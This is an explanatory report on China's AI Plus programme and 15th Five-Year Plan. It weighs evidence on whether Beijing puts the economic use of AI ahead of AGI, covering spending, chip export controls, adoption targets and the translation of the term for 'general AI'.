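# China's emphasis on applying AI to economic growth rather than pursuing AGI, and its effect on safety policy

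## What does it mean to put AI's use in the economy ahead of AGI?

China's government treats artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a tool for making the rest of the economy more productive, including factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Its national programme for doing this is called AI Plus, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, builds on it. The leading American AI companies speak more often of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Commentators have generalised from this contrast that China wants AI it can use, while America wants AGI first. This matters for safety because a government that regards AI as an industrial tool may guard against different dangers from one that expects AI to surpass human intelligence.

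Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, wrote in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). An article in Asia Times reduces the claim to a slogan, "America is building AI; China is deploying it". The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also argues that deployment at scale decides national power and that China may already be years ahead at it.

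### The terms

Writers disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. The definition above requires human-level performance on most intellectual tasks. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, requires an autonomous system that outperforms experts in virtually every domain. A program that reads chest X-rays better than any radiologist meets neither definition, because it does only one job. A single system that could do the desk work of a radiologist, an accountant and a lawyer would come much closer. Superintelligence is a still higher level, at which AI far exceeds human ability and could, for example, design drugs that no team of specialists could have found.

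A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The term is relative, so the best chatbot of two years ago no longer qualifies, and a frontier model need not be AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" loosely, for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots built on such models.

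An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, including its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training. As *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, users can then run and modify the model without restriction. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, releases many of its Qwen models this way, and the head of Airbnb has told reporters that his company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Airbnb's use of a model that Alibaba developed is a small example of diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through firms, public services and households.

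### Three claims in one

The claim that China puts AI's use in the economy ahead of AGI can be about its goals, its spending and effort, or its beliefs about how near AGI is. Such a claim may be true of a country in one of these senses but not another.

There is decent evidence that China and the United States talk differently about their goals for AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, contrasts a Washington debate that sometimes takes the form of a "race to AGI" with a less abstract one in Beijing about economic and industrial applications. But the popular version of this contrast oddly compares the Chinese state with American companies. The difference is smaller when companies are compared with companies. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and American Affairs reports the same of the heads of Moonshot and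 Zhipu, two Chinese start-ups that build large models. The difference is also smaller when governments are compared with governments. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of specialists' comments on the new five-year plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa observes that the plan and the US government's AI Action Plan both aim to speed up AI's development and diffusion. He finds a larger difference in how much of the work each government gives to the state.

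US technology companies appear to spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Chan's testimony puts Alibaba's AI investment at over $53 billion across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned, as of April, to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chinese budgets have grown since. According to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a South Korean commentary from autumn 2026, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has taken out a $29.6 billion loan to help raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and Tencent's second-quarter capital spending rose 176 percent from a year earlier.

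It is hard to infer a preference from these numbers, though. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, and Chinese start-ups have far less capital than their American rivals. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a laboratory is unable to buy chips or does not want them. Chan cites both the constraints and Beijing's priorities as causes, but does not try to say how much each contributes. A data centre's budget does not reveal its purpose either, since the same chips can train a frontier model or answer a hospital's queries.

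Beliefs about when AGI will arrive are the hardest part to pin down. American AI leaders have stated theirs publicly. In DigiChina's collection, the writer Johanna Costigan recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted an equivalent within 12 to 24 months. An essay in American Affairs describes at least three schools of thought in China. Some founders expect AGI to come from ever larger language models. Proponents of "embodied AI" tend to doubt that and look to robots and self-driving cars, which learn from the physical world. A third school, which the essay describes as perhaps the most influential in practice, treats AI as something like electricity. Its best-known advocate, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was feasible at all.

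American Affairs warns against attributing Lee's view to the Chinese government. In its reading, the central government has not yet settled on any single approach. That seems the safer reading, because a published plan to spread today's AI is compatible with almost any private forecast about AGI.

Whether a company or state wants AGI, how soon it expects AGI and what it works on now are separate questions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, yet his company works with much less computing power than its American competitors. A state could be in a similar position. It might want AGI but think it is twenty years away, and put its money into factory robots in the meantime. Or it might expect AGI soon but concentrate on existing tools because it lacks the chips for anything else. Either state would appear to put AI's use first, but only the second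 would have a pressing reason to prepare for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

### Why spreading a technology might matter more than inventing it

The comparison with electricity draws on the economic theory of "general-purpose" technologies, which nearly every sector can use and which lead people to reorganise their work. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but for years afterwards many factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had stood and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, when many more people knew how to use electric power and engineers had given each machine its own motor and laid out factories around the flow of work.

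Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses this pattern to explain the rise and fall of great powers. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) summarises the argument of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which is that long-run growth comes from the broad adoption of general-purpose technologies, not from dominance in a few "leading" industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he argues that no country can easily keep a foundational technology to itself, so being first confers a smaller advantage than it seems to. He also argues that productivity rises where ordinary firms adopt the technology, which they can do only if the country has trained a wide base of engineers, not just a few star inventors.

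He gives electric cars as an example of what does not count. AI is changing how companies make and maintain them, but they are not changing AI, so a lead in electric cars may enrich one sector without changing the wider economy much.

The historical evidence comes from Japan. In the late twentieth century, many American commentators feared that Japan's lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics would help it overtake the United States as the leading economy. Ding finds that productivity in the Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with the United States, but productivity growth in the industries that used it heavily fell far behind. Japan never became the leading economy.

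The economist Jason Furman makes a related point about demand. In an interview carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he wonders whether frontier laboratories are like carmakers building ever faster cars. In that case, the most powerful models would matter for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, as a top speed of 500 miles an hour would matter to racing drivers, but most other people could manage with far less.

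Ding's argument rests on a small sample of three industrial revolutions. More importantly, it assumes that AI will remain a tool like electricity, whose effects depend on people finding uses for it. Believers in a race to AGI reject that assumption. According to American Affairs, they see AGI as a threshold beyond which progress accelerates sharply, giving whoever crosses it first a decisive economic and military advantage. If they are right, a country could spread ordinary AI throughout its economy and still lose to one that reached AGI first. We can't tell from the history of motors and semiconductors whether they are right, because no earlier technology could do its own research.

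Ding's theory is also less favorable to China than people who cite it often suppose. He told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies, and he expects a party-led model of development to make China less effective at adopting AI at scale, since small firms take up a general-purpose technology for market reasons. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States, though China had far more users in total (about 150 million to 58 million). These figures cover personal use and reveal little about factories, so they are weak evidence against the Stimson Center's "years ahead", but they do show that prioritizing diffusion does not guarantee it. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, argues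 more generally in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that foreign observers keep mistaking ambitions in Chinese central policy documents for achievements.

### How to read a Chinese policy document

Those documents come from a layered system. The Communist Party is at the top, and its Politburo, a body of about two dozen leaders, sets the political line. The State Council, the central government's cabinet, turns that line into programmes. Ministries and agencies write the detail for their own fields, and provinces and cities carry it out. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a politically centralised and administratively decentralised arrangement, in which the centre sends written directives and local officials interpret them before implementing them.

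The directives differ a good deal in force.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Everyone, within the limits of the law |
| Ministerial rule | A ministry or agency | Firms and people in the agency's field |
| Mandatory national standard (code GB) | National standards authorities | Anyone who offers a product or service within its scope |
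| Five-year plan | State Council drafts, National People's Congress approves | Mainly government bodies, as a set of goals |
| "Opinion" (*yijian*) | State Council, ministries or Party bodies | Lower levels of government, as a set of tasks |
| Local regulation or measures | A province or city | At most, people and firms in that place |
| Recommended standard (code GB/T), guideline, framework | Standards bodies, agencies, expert committees | No one directly, unless a rule or contract refers to it |

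The English titles of Chinese policy documents can mislead. An "opinion" is a firm instruction from a higher office to lower ones. "Measures" may be either a ministerial rule that carries penalties or a city's list of subsidies.

The distinction between binding and non-binding is also less clear than the table suggests. Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg describe many informal directives that are not formally law but that officials treat as law in practice. Some are clear about what officials should promote, some about what they should forbid, and some are deliberately vague to leave room for local experiments. In *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, Horsley describes how the State Council tried to bring more order to this system in May 2018. It imposed detailed requirements on the "red-headed" documents (named for their official letterhead) that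 agencies use to issue guidance.

A five-year plan has little legal force, since no company is fined for failing to fulfil it, but it ranks near the top in political weight. Ministries and provinces write their own plans to match it, and local officials win promotion through visible results in the sectors it favours. Computing vouchers, which are subsidies for renting data-centre time, are one example of how national priorities spread. The national planning commission encouraged them in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and many others now issue them and compete on generosity. A city's measures have much less influence on other governments. According to American Affairs, Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry. These sums indicate Hangzhou's priorities, but a neighbouring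 city may copy the scheme or ignore it.

Specialists therefore look at where a phrase appears in a plan and whether that has changed since the last one. Ben Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University, notes in DigiChina's collection that the previous five-year plan contained a single call to strengthen the role of companies in innovation. The new plan devotes a whole chapter to a similar call, which Murphy reads as a tacit admission that the problem has become worse. This is also why specialists have paid attention to one brief mention in the plan of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators translate as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

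Where a Chinese policy document places a topic is a more reliable guide to priorities than the document's numerical targets. For example, a January 2026 initiative from the industry ministry aims for 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027. American Affairs advises reading such figures as signs of general direction, because local officials work out the details.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which creates another translation problem throughout this subject. The word is used for food safety and workplace safety as well as cybersecurity and national security.

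In another comment in DigiChina's collection, the analyst Mei Danowski writes in one place that the five-year plan promotes "secure and reliable" information products and in another that it promotes "safe and reliable" ones, probably translating the same Chinese phrase. She explains that the aim is to reduce dependence on foreign products, but an English reader who saw only "safe and reliable" might think it was to prevent hazards such as fires. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may likewise be concerned about a model that escapes human control, a chatbot that produces banned political content, a leak of patient records or reliance on American chips. To tell which, the reader has to look at the dangers the official lists and the agency assigned to deal with them.

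## What do China's national plans want from AI, and why?

Chinese planners were looking for economic uses for AI well before ChatGPT. In 2015 the State Council launched Internet Plus, a programme for bringing shops, taxis and restaurants online, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* notes that AI was the eleventh item on its list. Two years later AI got its own national plan, the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in the field by 2030. According to RAND, Beijing's economic targets for 2030 were an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. Based on those targets, planners expected about ten times as much value from industries that use AI as from the AI industry itself.

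The phrase "AI Plus" came later. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* traces it to the 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of the government's plans to the National People's Congress. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025), by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, dates the programme's launch to the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2024, where Party leaders set economic priorities for the coming year. By either account, officials took months to explain what the programme covered.

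In April 2025 Xi Jinping spoke about AI at a Politburo study session, a regular meeting at which the leaders hear a lecture and Xi gives instructions. He called for AI development to be oriented towards applications, for "self-reliance", and for an "autonomously controllable" ecosystem of AI hardware and software. These demands can conflict. For example, a hospital that has to use Chinese chips may have to wait for a diagnostic tool or accept a less accurate one than it might get with American chips.

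### What AI Plus covers

In August 2025, the State Council set out the programme in its *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence Plus" Action*, which divides the work into six fields.

| Field | Examples from the Opinions |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI models for research, open scientific datasets, new methods even in philosophy |
| Industry | AI in design, testing and production; farm robots and drones; AI agents in finance, law and logistics |
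| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, household robots, companionship apps |
| Public well-being | AI teachers, health assistants, help with diagnosis in local clinics, care for elderly people |
| Governance | City management, disaster warning, workplace-safety checks, policing of the internet |
| Global cooperation | Open-source models, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

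The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, coordinates all this, while ministries and provinces write their own programmes. The State Council promises more public funding and more capital from investors who can wait years for a return, and it intends to use government purchasing to create demand. It wants publicly funded projects to open up their data. It also encourages universities to count contributions to open-source software towards students' credits and lecturers' assessments.

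The most concrete instrument is the "pilot base", a shared facility where companies can develop and test an application before selling it widely. The NDRC plans such bases in fields including manufacturing, healthcare, transport, finance and energy. Each should offer standardised computing, data and models, so that a small company building a tool to spot faults in power lines, for example, does not have to assemble these itself.

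Besides promoting applications, the State Council's AI Plus plan calls for new model architectures, more efficient training, better domestic chips and very large computing clusters. Trivium China reads the passage on efficient training as an attempt to get round American chip controls. The Opinions also contain a short section on security, but the drafters fairly clearly put development first. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who took part in the drafting, told an interviewer that they agreed "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk", according to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*.

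The National People's Congress wrote AI Plus into the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government pledges to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". The plan keeps the same six fields and adds detail, such as AI that helps regulate power grids and explore for energy, and robots that work where labour is short or conditions are dangerous. It also lists embodied AI as an industry of the future, alongside nuclear fusion and quantum technology. A separate chapter covers the supply of computing power, models and data, and briefly mentions exploring "general AI".

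In September 2026 the industry ministry and the NDRC followed with a more detailed five-year plan for electronics and information technology. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile*, a Romanian summary, the plan aims for more than 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) in sector revenue by 2030. It also foresees much wider use of smart devices, including humanoid robots and self-driving systems.

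### The 70 and 90 percent targets

The word "penetration" comes from the best-known targets in AI Plus. The State Council wants the penetration, or "adoption rate", of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Terminals are devices such as phones, computers, cars, robots and wearables. The goal for 2035 is a new stage of "intelligent economy and society", without a numerical target.

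The document does not say what these are percentages of, which could be people, households, companies or devices. Nor does it say how often somebody must use an AI application to count as having adopted it, or how new a device must be to belong to the "new generation". Commentators have interpreted the figures differently. Geopolitechs takes the 2027 target to mean 70 percent of people in China, while ChinaTalk writes of 70 percent of "the country". The headline of Singer's article refers to China integrating AI into "90 percent of its economy".

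The adoption rate depends heavily on what officials count. Take a town with 1,000 adults and 50 factories. If 900 of the adults carry a phone with a built-in AI assistant but no factory has adopted AI, the town is at 90 percent when officials count adults and at zero when they count factories. Neither count measures the share of the town's output that depends on AI, so the headline about 90 percent of the economy is a misreading. The five-year plan does set a target for a share of the economy, but it is for the core digital industries, which should produce 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030, up from 10.5 percent in 2024.

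In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where Beijing wants them to direct their efforts. She thinks readers should not take the figures literally. The five-year plan supports her view. Its table of 20 headline indicators, eight of them binding, covers matters such as grain production, air quality and years of schooling. None measures AI adoption, although the State Council had published the 70 and 90 percent targets only seven months earlier.

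Although there is no objective way to check whether China has met the targets, ChinaTalk expects them to push ministries, provinces and cities to create programmes that show their commitment. The risk is that local officials could report hundreds of new AI projects without anyone checking whether they work. The NDRC seems to be aware of this. In a published interview about AI Plus, one of its officials promised to avoid "superficial or herd-like behavior". Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better measure of success than the number of robots in use.

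### Will it work, and who will pay?

Singer doubts that China can spread AI through its economy this quickly, mainly because of funding. In his account, Internet Plus worked because the government sent a clear signal and local governments and private investors then supplied the capital. China was then adding an average of 238 venture funds a year, and its share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. But in the second quarter of 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade.

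He also argues that investors will need more patience with AI than they did with food delivery. When China rolled out mobile payments and delivery apps, the technology already worked, and companies needed capital mostly to win customers and organise logistics. A hospital that adopts a chatbot must spend months or years fitting it to medical routines, regulations and older computer systems. Singer expects most AI Plus projects to stall before they get that far. The state could fund projects in place of private investors, but he thinks slow growth and local government debt will limit how much it can do.

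This is a good reason to doubt that the economy will transform rapidly, but a weaker reason to doubt that China will meet the State Council's targets as written, since people may well replace their old phones with AI phones whether or not venture capital recovers.

The shortage of money has persisted. Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 20 November that Chinese technology companies find it increasingly hard to keep "finding the money to keep up". The Bulgarian article *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект*, from Dir.bg, cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that large Chinese technology companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. Revenue from their own models will cover less than 8 percent of that. Releasing models openly makes it harder to earn more. Dozens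 of rival providers offer the start-up Z.ai's models, often at lower prices than Z.ai charges, which helps the models spread but makes it harder for Z.ai to fund the next one.

The Chinese state's contribution is hard to measure. According to enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a September 2026 New York Times report, state-led funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more in 2025. American private investment in AI came to $285 billion in 2025 alone, while the $184 billion was spread over 24 years, an average of less than $8 billion a year. World Journal's *北京挹注AI實力 經濟卻陷通縮泥淖*, a Chinese-language summary of another New York Times article, traces the $184 billion to Stanford University's AI Index and cautions that Beijing's actual spending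 is difficult to count.

Comparisons of Chinese and US AI investment within a single year vary widely depending on what they include. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites the investment firm Capital Group on the largest technology companies. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a broader estimate by researchers affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank.

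| Measure | China | United States | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | about $280 billion | 1 to 23 | Dir.bg |
| Capital spending by major technology companies, 2026 | $118 billion | $791 billion | 1 to 6.7 | Bamboo Works |
| All AI-related spending, 2026 | $220 billion | $840 billion | 1 to 3.8 | The Korea Times |

The United States is far ahead on every measure, but the gap is much narrower when spending outside the biggest technology companies is included. A good deal of Chinese state money goes into hardware. *La strategia cinese per l'IA* (Miele, 2026) lists three rounds of the national semiconductor fund since 2014, of $20 billion, $29.5 billion and $47.5 billion. The national fund for the AI industry, set up in 2025, has $8.2 billion. Beijing is also reportedly considering a network of data centres that would cost about 2 trillion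 yuan ($295 billion) over five years, though Bamboo Works notes that the details remain unsettled. This spending is slightly odd for a programme that emphasises applications. In the same interview about AI Plus, the NDRC official named an "overemphasis on hardware" as one of the problems the programme should correct. None of these funds clearly pays for the slow work in hospitals and factories that Singer has in mind.

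Evidence on actual adoption is limited. CSIS cites a McKinsey survey in which 56 percent of organisations in Greater China used AI, almost the same as the 57 percent in North America, but an organisation can answer yes to such a question if one department uses one chatbot. China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States, but many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China's vice minister of industry, Xin Guobin, claimed that AI was "largely integrated across the entire industrial chain". Alongside this claim, he gave figures for technical standards (nearly 200) and national computing capacity, which measure preparation for using AI more than actual use.

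A 2022 survey cited by Trivium China also gives some reason to doubt Xin's description. Only 4.5 percent of executives at state-owned companies said their digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60 percent said it was still at an early stage. These companies dominate heavy industry, and the government wants them to lead the adoption of AI. They may have improved since 2022, but a steelworks that still keeps its maintenance records on paper has to digitise them before AI can predict when a furnace will fail.

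AI has also added less to growth in China than in the United States so far. The China Finance 40 Forum team expects AI investment to contribute nearly 1.3 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2026 and less than 0.4 points to Chinese growth. These estimates count spending on data centres and equipment, so they are weak evidence of whether AI has made anyone more productive. The gap is still surprising, given that China treats AI as a source of growth. In October the Party newspaper, People's Daily, urged the public to have more confidence in China's approach after people claimed online that the country was failing to use AI productively.

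### Why the emphasis on growth?

China's population is ageing quickly. About 22 percent are over 60, and Trivium China cites a forecast that the share will reach 32.5 percent by 2035. The fertility rate in 2024 was about 1.0 children per woman, less than half the rate needed to keep the population stable. Trivium China reports that the leadership wants the economy to grow by an average of at least 4.5 percent a year until 2035. If the workforce shrank by 1 percent a year, for instance, output per worker would have to rise by about 5.5 percent a year to achieve that.

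This is why Chinese documents refer so often to total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. A factory that makes more shirts with the same staff, hours and equipment has raised its total factor productivity. Xi's slogan for the effort is "new quality productive forces", and officials regard AI as one of the main ways to develop them. The five-year plan accordingly expects labour productivity to grow faster than GDP, as it did in 2025, when labour productivity grew 6.1 percent and GDP grew 5 percent.

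Weak demand is a more immediate problem. The five-year plan acknowledges that "effective demand is sluggish" and describes an acute mismatch between strong supply and weak demand. World Journal reports that youth unemployment, excluding students, was 18.9 percent in August 2026, and that domestic car sales fell by 20 percent and home sales by 14 percent in the first half of the year. The consumer section of AI Plus is partly meant to give households new products to buy.

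AI probably can't do much about this. A robot that lowers the cost of making a car does not help a carmaker whose customers have stopped buying. The sociologist Sun Liping asks who can afford the large quantities of sophisticated goods that China can produce. Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford, adds that state spending on technology leaves less money for jobs and consumption. AI might even make the problem worse if it replaced workers faster than it created jobs, a risk that the State Council briefly acknowledges in the Opinions.

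Beijing seems to want more than growth, which makes these criticisms easier to answer. Xi said in a March 2026 speech that China could not look only at GDP growth, and he stressed its "hard power" and advanced industries. This fits the third reason for emphasizing applications, industrial upgrading. Rich countries have often let older industries move abroad as they developed new ones. Arcesati argues that Xi wants to keep both, using AI to make mines, chemical works and factories more competitive. The five-year plan commits the government to keeping manufacturing at an "appropriate" share of the economy. China has an advantage here because its factories produce a lot of data and offer many places to try out AI.

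### Chips: choice or constraint?

A race to build the largest models would also be difficult for China. Training such a model takes thousands of advanced chips working together, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. RAND reports that earlier restrictions on chipmaking equipment set back China's own mass production of chips by years. It found in mid-2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's chips. Dir.bg reports that Chinese companies have about one eighth as much computing power as their American competitors. The NDRC official hinted that these limits had influenced policy when he said AI Plus would let "the certainty of AI applications" offset "uncertainties in technology and external environments".

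Beijing published its targets for AI in other industries in 2017, five years before the main chip controls, so a lack of alternatives probably does not explain China's emphasis on applications. Its reasons to do with ageing and manufacturing would also remain if the controls were lifted.

Beijing has also hesitated to buy better chips when it could. After the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to vetted Chinese customers, Arcesati observed that Xi was "not exactly jubilant". The government was encouraging data centres to switch to domestic chips, and it seemed to want foreign ones only for more advanced work. If it had expected AGI within a few years and believed that the first country to reach it would win, it would probably have bought as many as it could. But this evidence is suggestive at best, because Beijing may have hesitated because it expected Washington to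 cut off the supply again.

Chinese companies look more constrained than the state. Many rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, where they can use American chips that they could not import. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Companies would probably not rent computing power abroad if small models and domestic chips met their needs.

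The US government moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if the centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to computing power equivalent to more than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one towards this threshold. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

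The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products and videos. A Chinese online shop can therefore keep renting chips abroad for its product recommendations, while a laboratory will find it much harder to train a large model there. To that extent, the rule pushes Chinese companies towards the uses of AI that the Chinese government already favours.

But a shortage of chips hampers applications too. A chip has to run the model every time someone consults an AI doctor or an agent processes an invoice, and if AI Plus succeeds there will be billions of such requests. RAND points out that Chinese companies have to ration computing power between training models and running them. The shortage favours small, efficient models, which are often good enough for ordinary business, but even with these, wide adoption would not be cheap.

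On balance, the emphasis on applications looks like a choice that the chip shortage has reinforced. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes China as constrained "to some extent" by export controls. This doesn't settle what Beijing would do with unlimited chips. The five-year plan includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which could serve hospitals and factories or train much larger models.

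### Military aims

ChinaTalk found that the AI Plus Opinions, which emphasise growth, do not mention defence or the military and mention national security only once, in a passage on domestic governance. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions national security 24 times.

The five-year plan covers military aims in separate chapters on defence, in which the government promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces". Nishanth P, in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*, reads this as a priority for AI, autonomous systems and military networks in the People's Liberation Army. The plan also provides for better channels for the military to adopt advanced civilian technology, and for closer links between "new quality productive forces", a slogan for economic productivity, and "new-type combat capabilities".

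A technology park outside Beijing that Xi visited in February 2026 shows the same mixture. According to enikos.gr, he watched a pair of robotic hands thread a needle there. The park's exhibition hall also shows chips for nuclear missiles and brain implants that might help paralysed patients speak.

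## Does the Chinese state also want AGI?

China's national plans concentrate on AI's uses in the economy, and analysts disagree about whether Beijing also wants AGI. Much of the disagreement is about how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), a term that appears in only a few national documents.

### One term, two readings

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is AI that isn't limited to one job. *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general, common or usable for many purposes. A chatbot that drafts contracts, translates menus and fixes spreadsheets is general-purpose, even if a professional would do each task better. China already has plenty of general-purpose AI, but it is debatable whether anyone has AGI.

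Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the Chinese term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, cautions in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) that the term does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI" in English.

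The adjective *tongyong* is an ordinary one. The Chinese text of the 15th Five-Year Plan distinguishes *tongyong* quantum computers from special-purpose ones and includes *tongyong* on-board computers in a list of space technologies. The word doesn't imply human-level intelligence in either case, so readers have to work out from the context what officials mean when they apply it to AI.

### The 2017 plan

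The earliest national document in the debate is the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan. The term appears in a box listing eight fields of basic theory, as part of a longer phrase at the end of the entry on "big data intelligence". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) translates the phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and treats it as the start of a policy on AGI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the same phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories".

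The Chinese phrase can be read two ways, because its grammar doesn't show whether "general" describes the AI or the models. It could mean that researchers should study the mathematics of general AI, or that they should look for mathematical models that suit many kinds of AI. The second reading seems more likely, because the neighbouring topics in the entry, which include decision-making with incomplete information and computing with images, are fairly ordinary research problems. Even on the first reading, one topic at the end of a list is not evidence of a national goal. The Jamestown article itself says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not explicitly name AGI, although the characters for it appear in the phrase the article quotes.

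A different passage of the 2017 plan is better evidence of ambition. Under the heading of human-machine cooperation, the State Council calls for "blended and enhanced intelligence" whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This shows that planners were willing to set human-level performance as a research aim years before ChatGPT, although the passage describes people and machines working together rather than AGI in the usual sense.

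### The 2023 Politburo meeting

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo called on officials to "attach importance" to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI), create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. According to Heide, this was the first time a Politburo meeting readout had promoted general AI.

This remark comes from the Politburo's meeting of 28 April 2023, which was held to analyse the economic situation, according to CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023). AI Safety in China mistakenly places it at a Politburo study session. DigiChina counts only two study sessions on AI, in 2018 and 2025, and *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also introduces the 2025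 session as the first on AI since 2018.

The sentence about general AI came from a quarterly meeting on the economy, where it was one item among many. At a study session, which is devoted to one subject, it would have suggested that the leaders had considered general AI at some length.

In the South China Morning Post, Jiang and Feng translated the term as AGI, which they described as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies", and linked the remark to the excitement about ChatGPT. The state-run Economic Daily, which Heide quotes, defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition does not mention matching human beings, and someone who had just tried ChatGPT could have thought the chatbot already met much of it. The Politburo was most likely talking about the kind of AI that ChatGPT had made famous, without distinguishing chatbots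 from AGI.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The term returned in March 2026, in the five-year plan's section on models and algorithms. The plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (handling images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (many systems that solve problems together), and in the same sentence calls for exploring the "development paths" of *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

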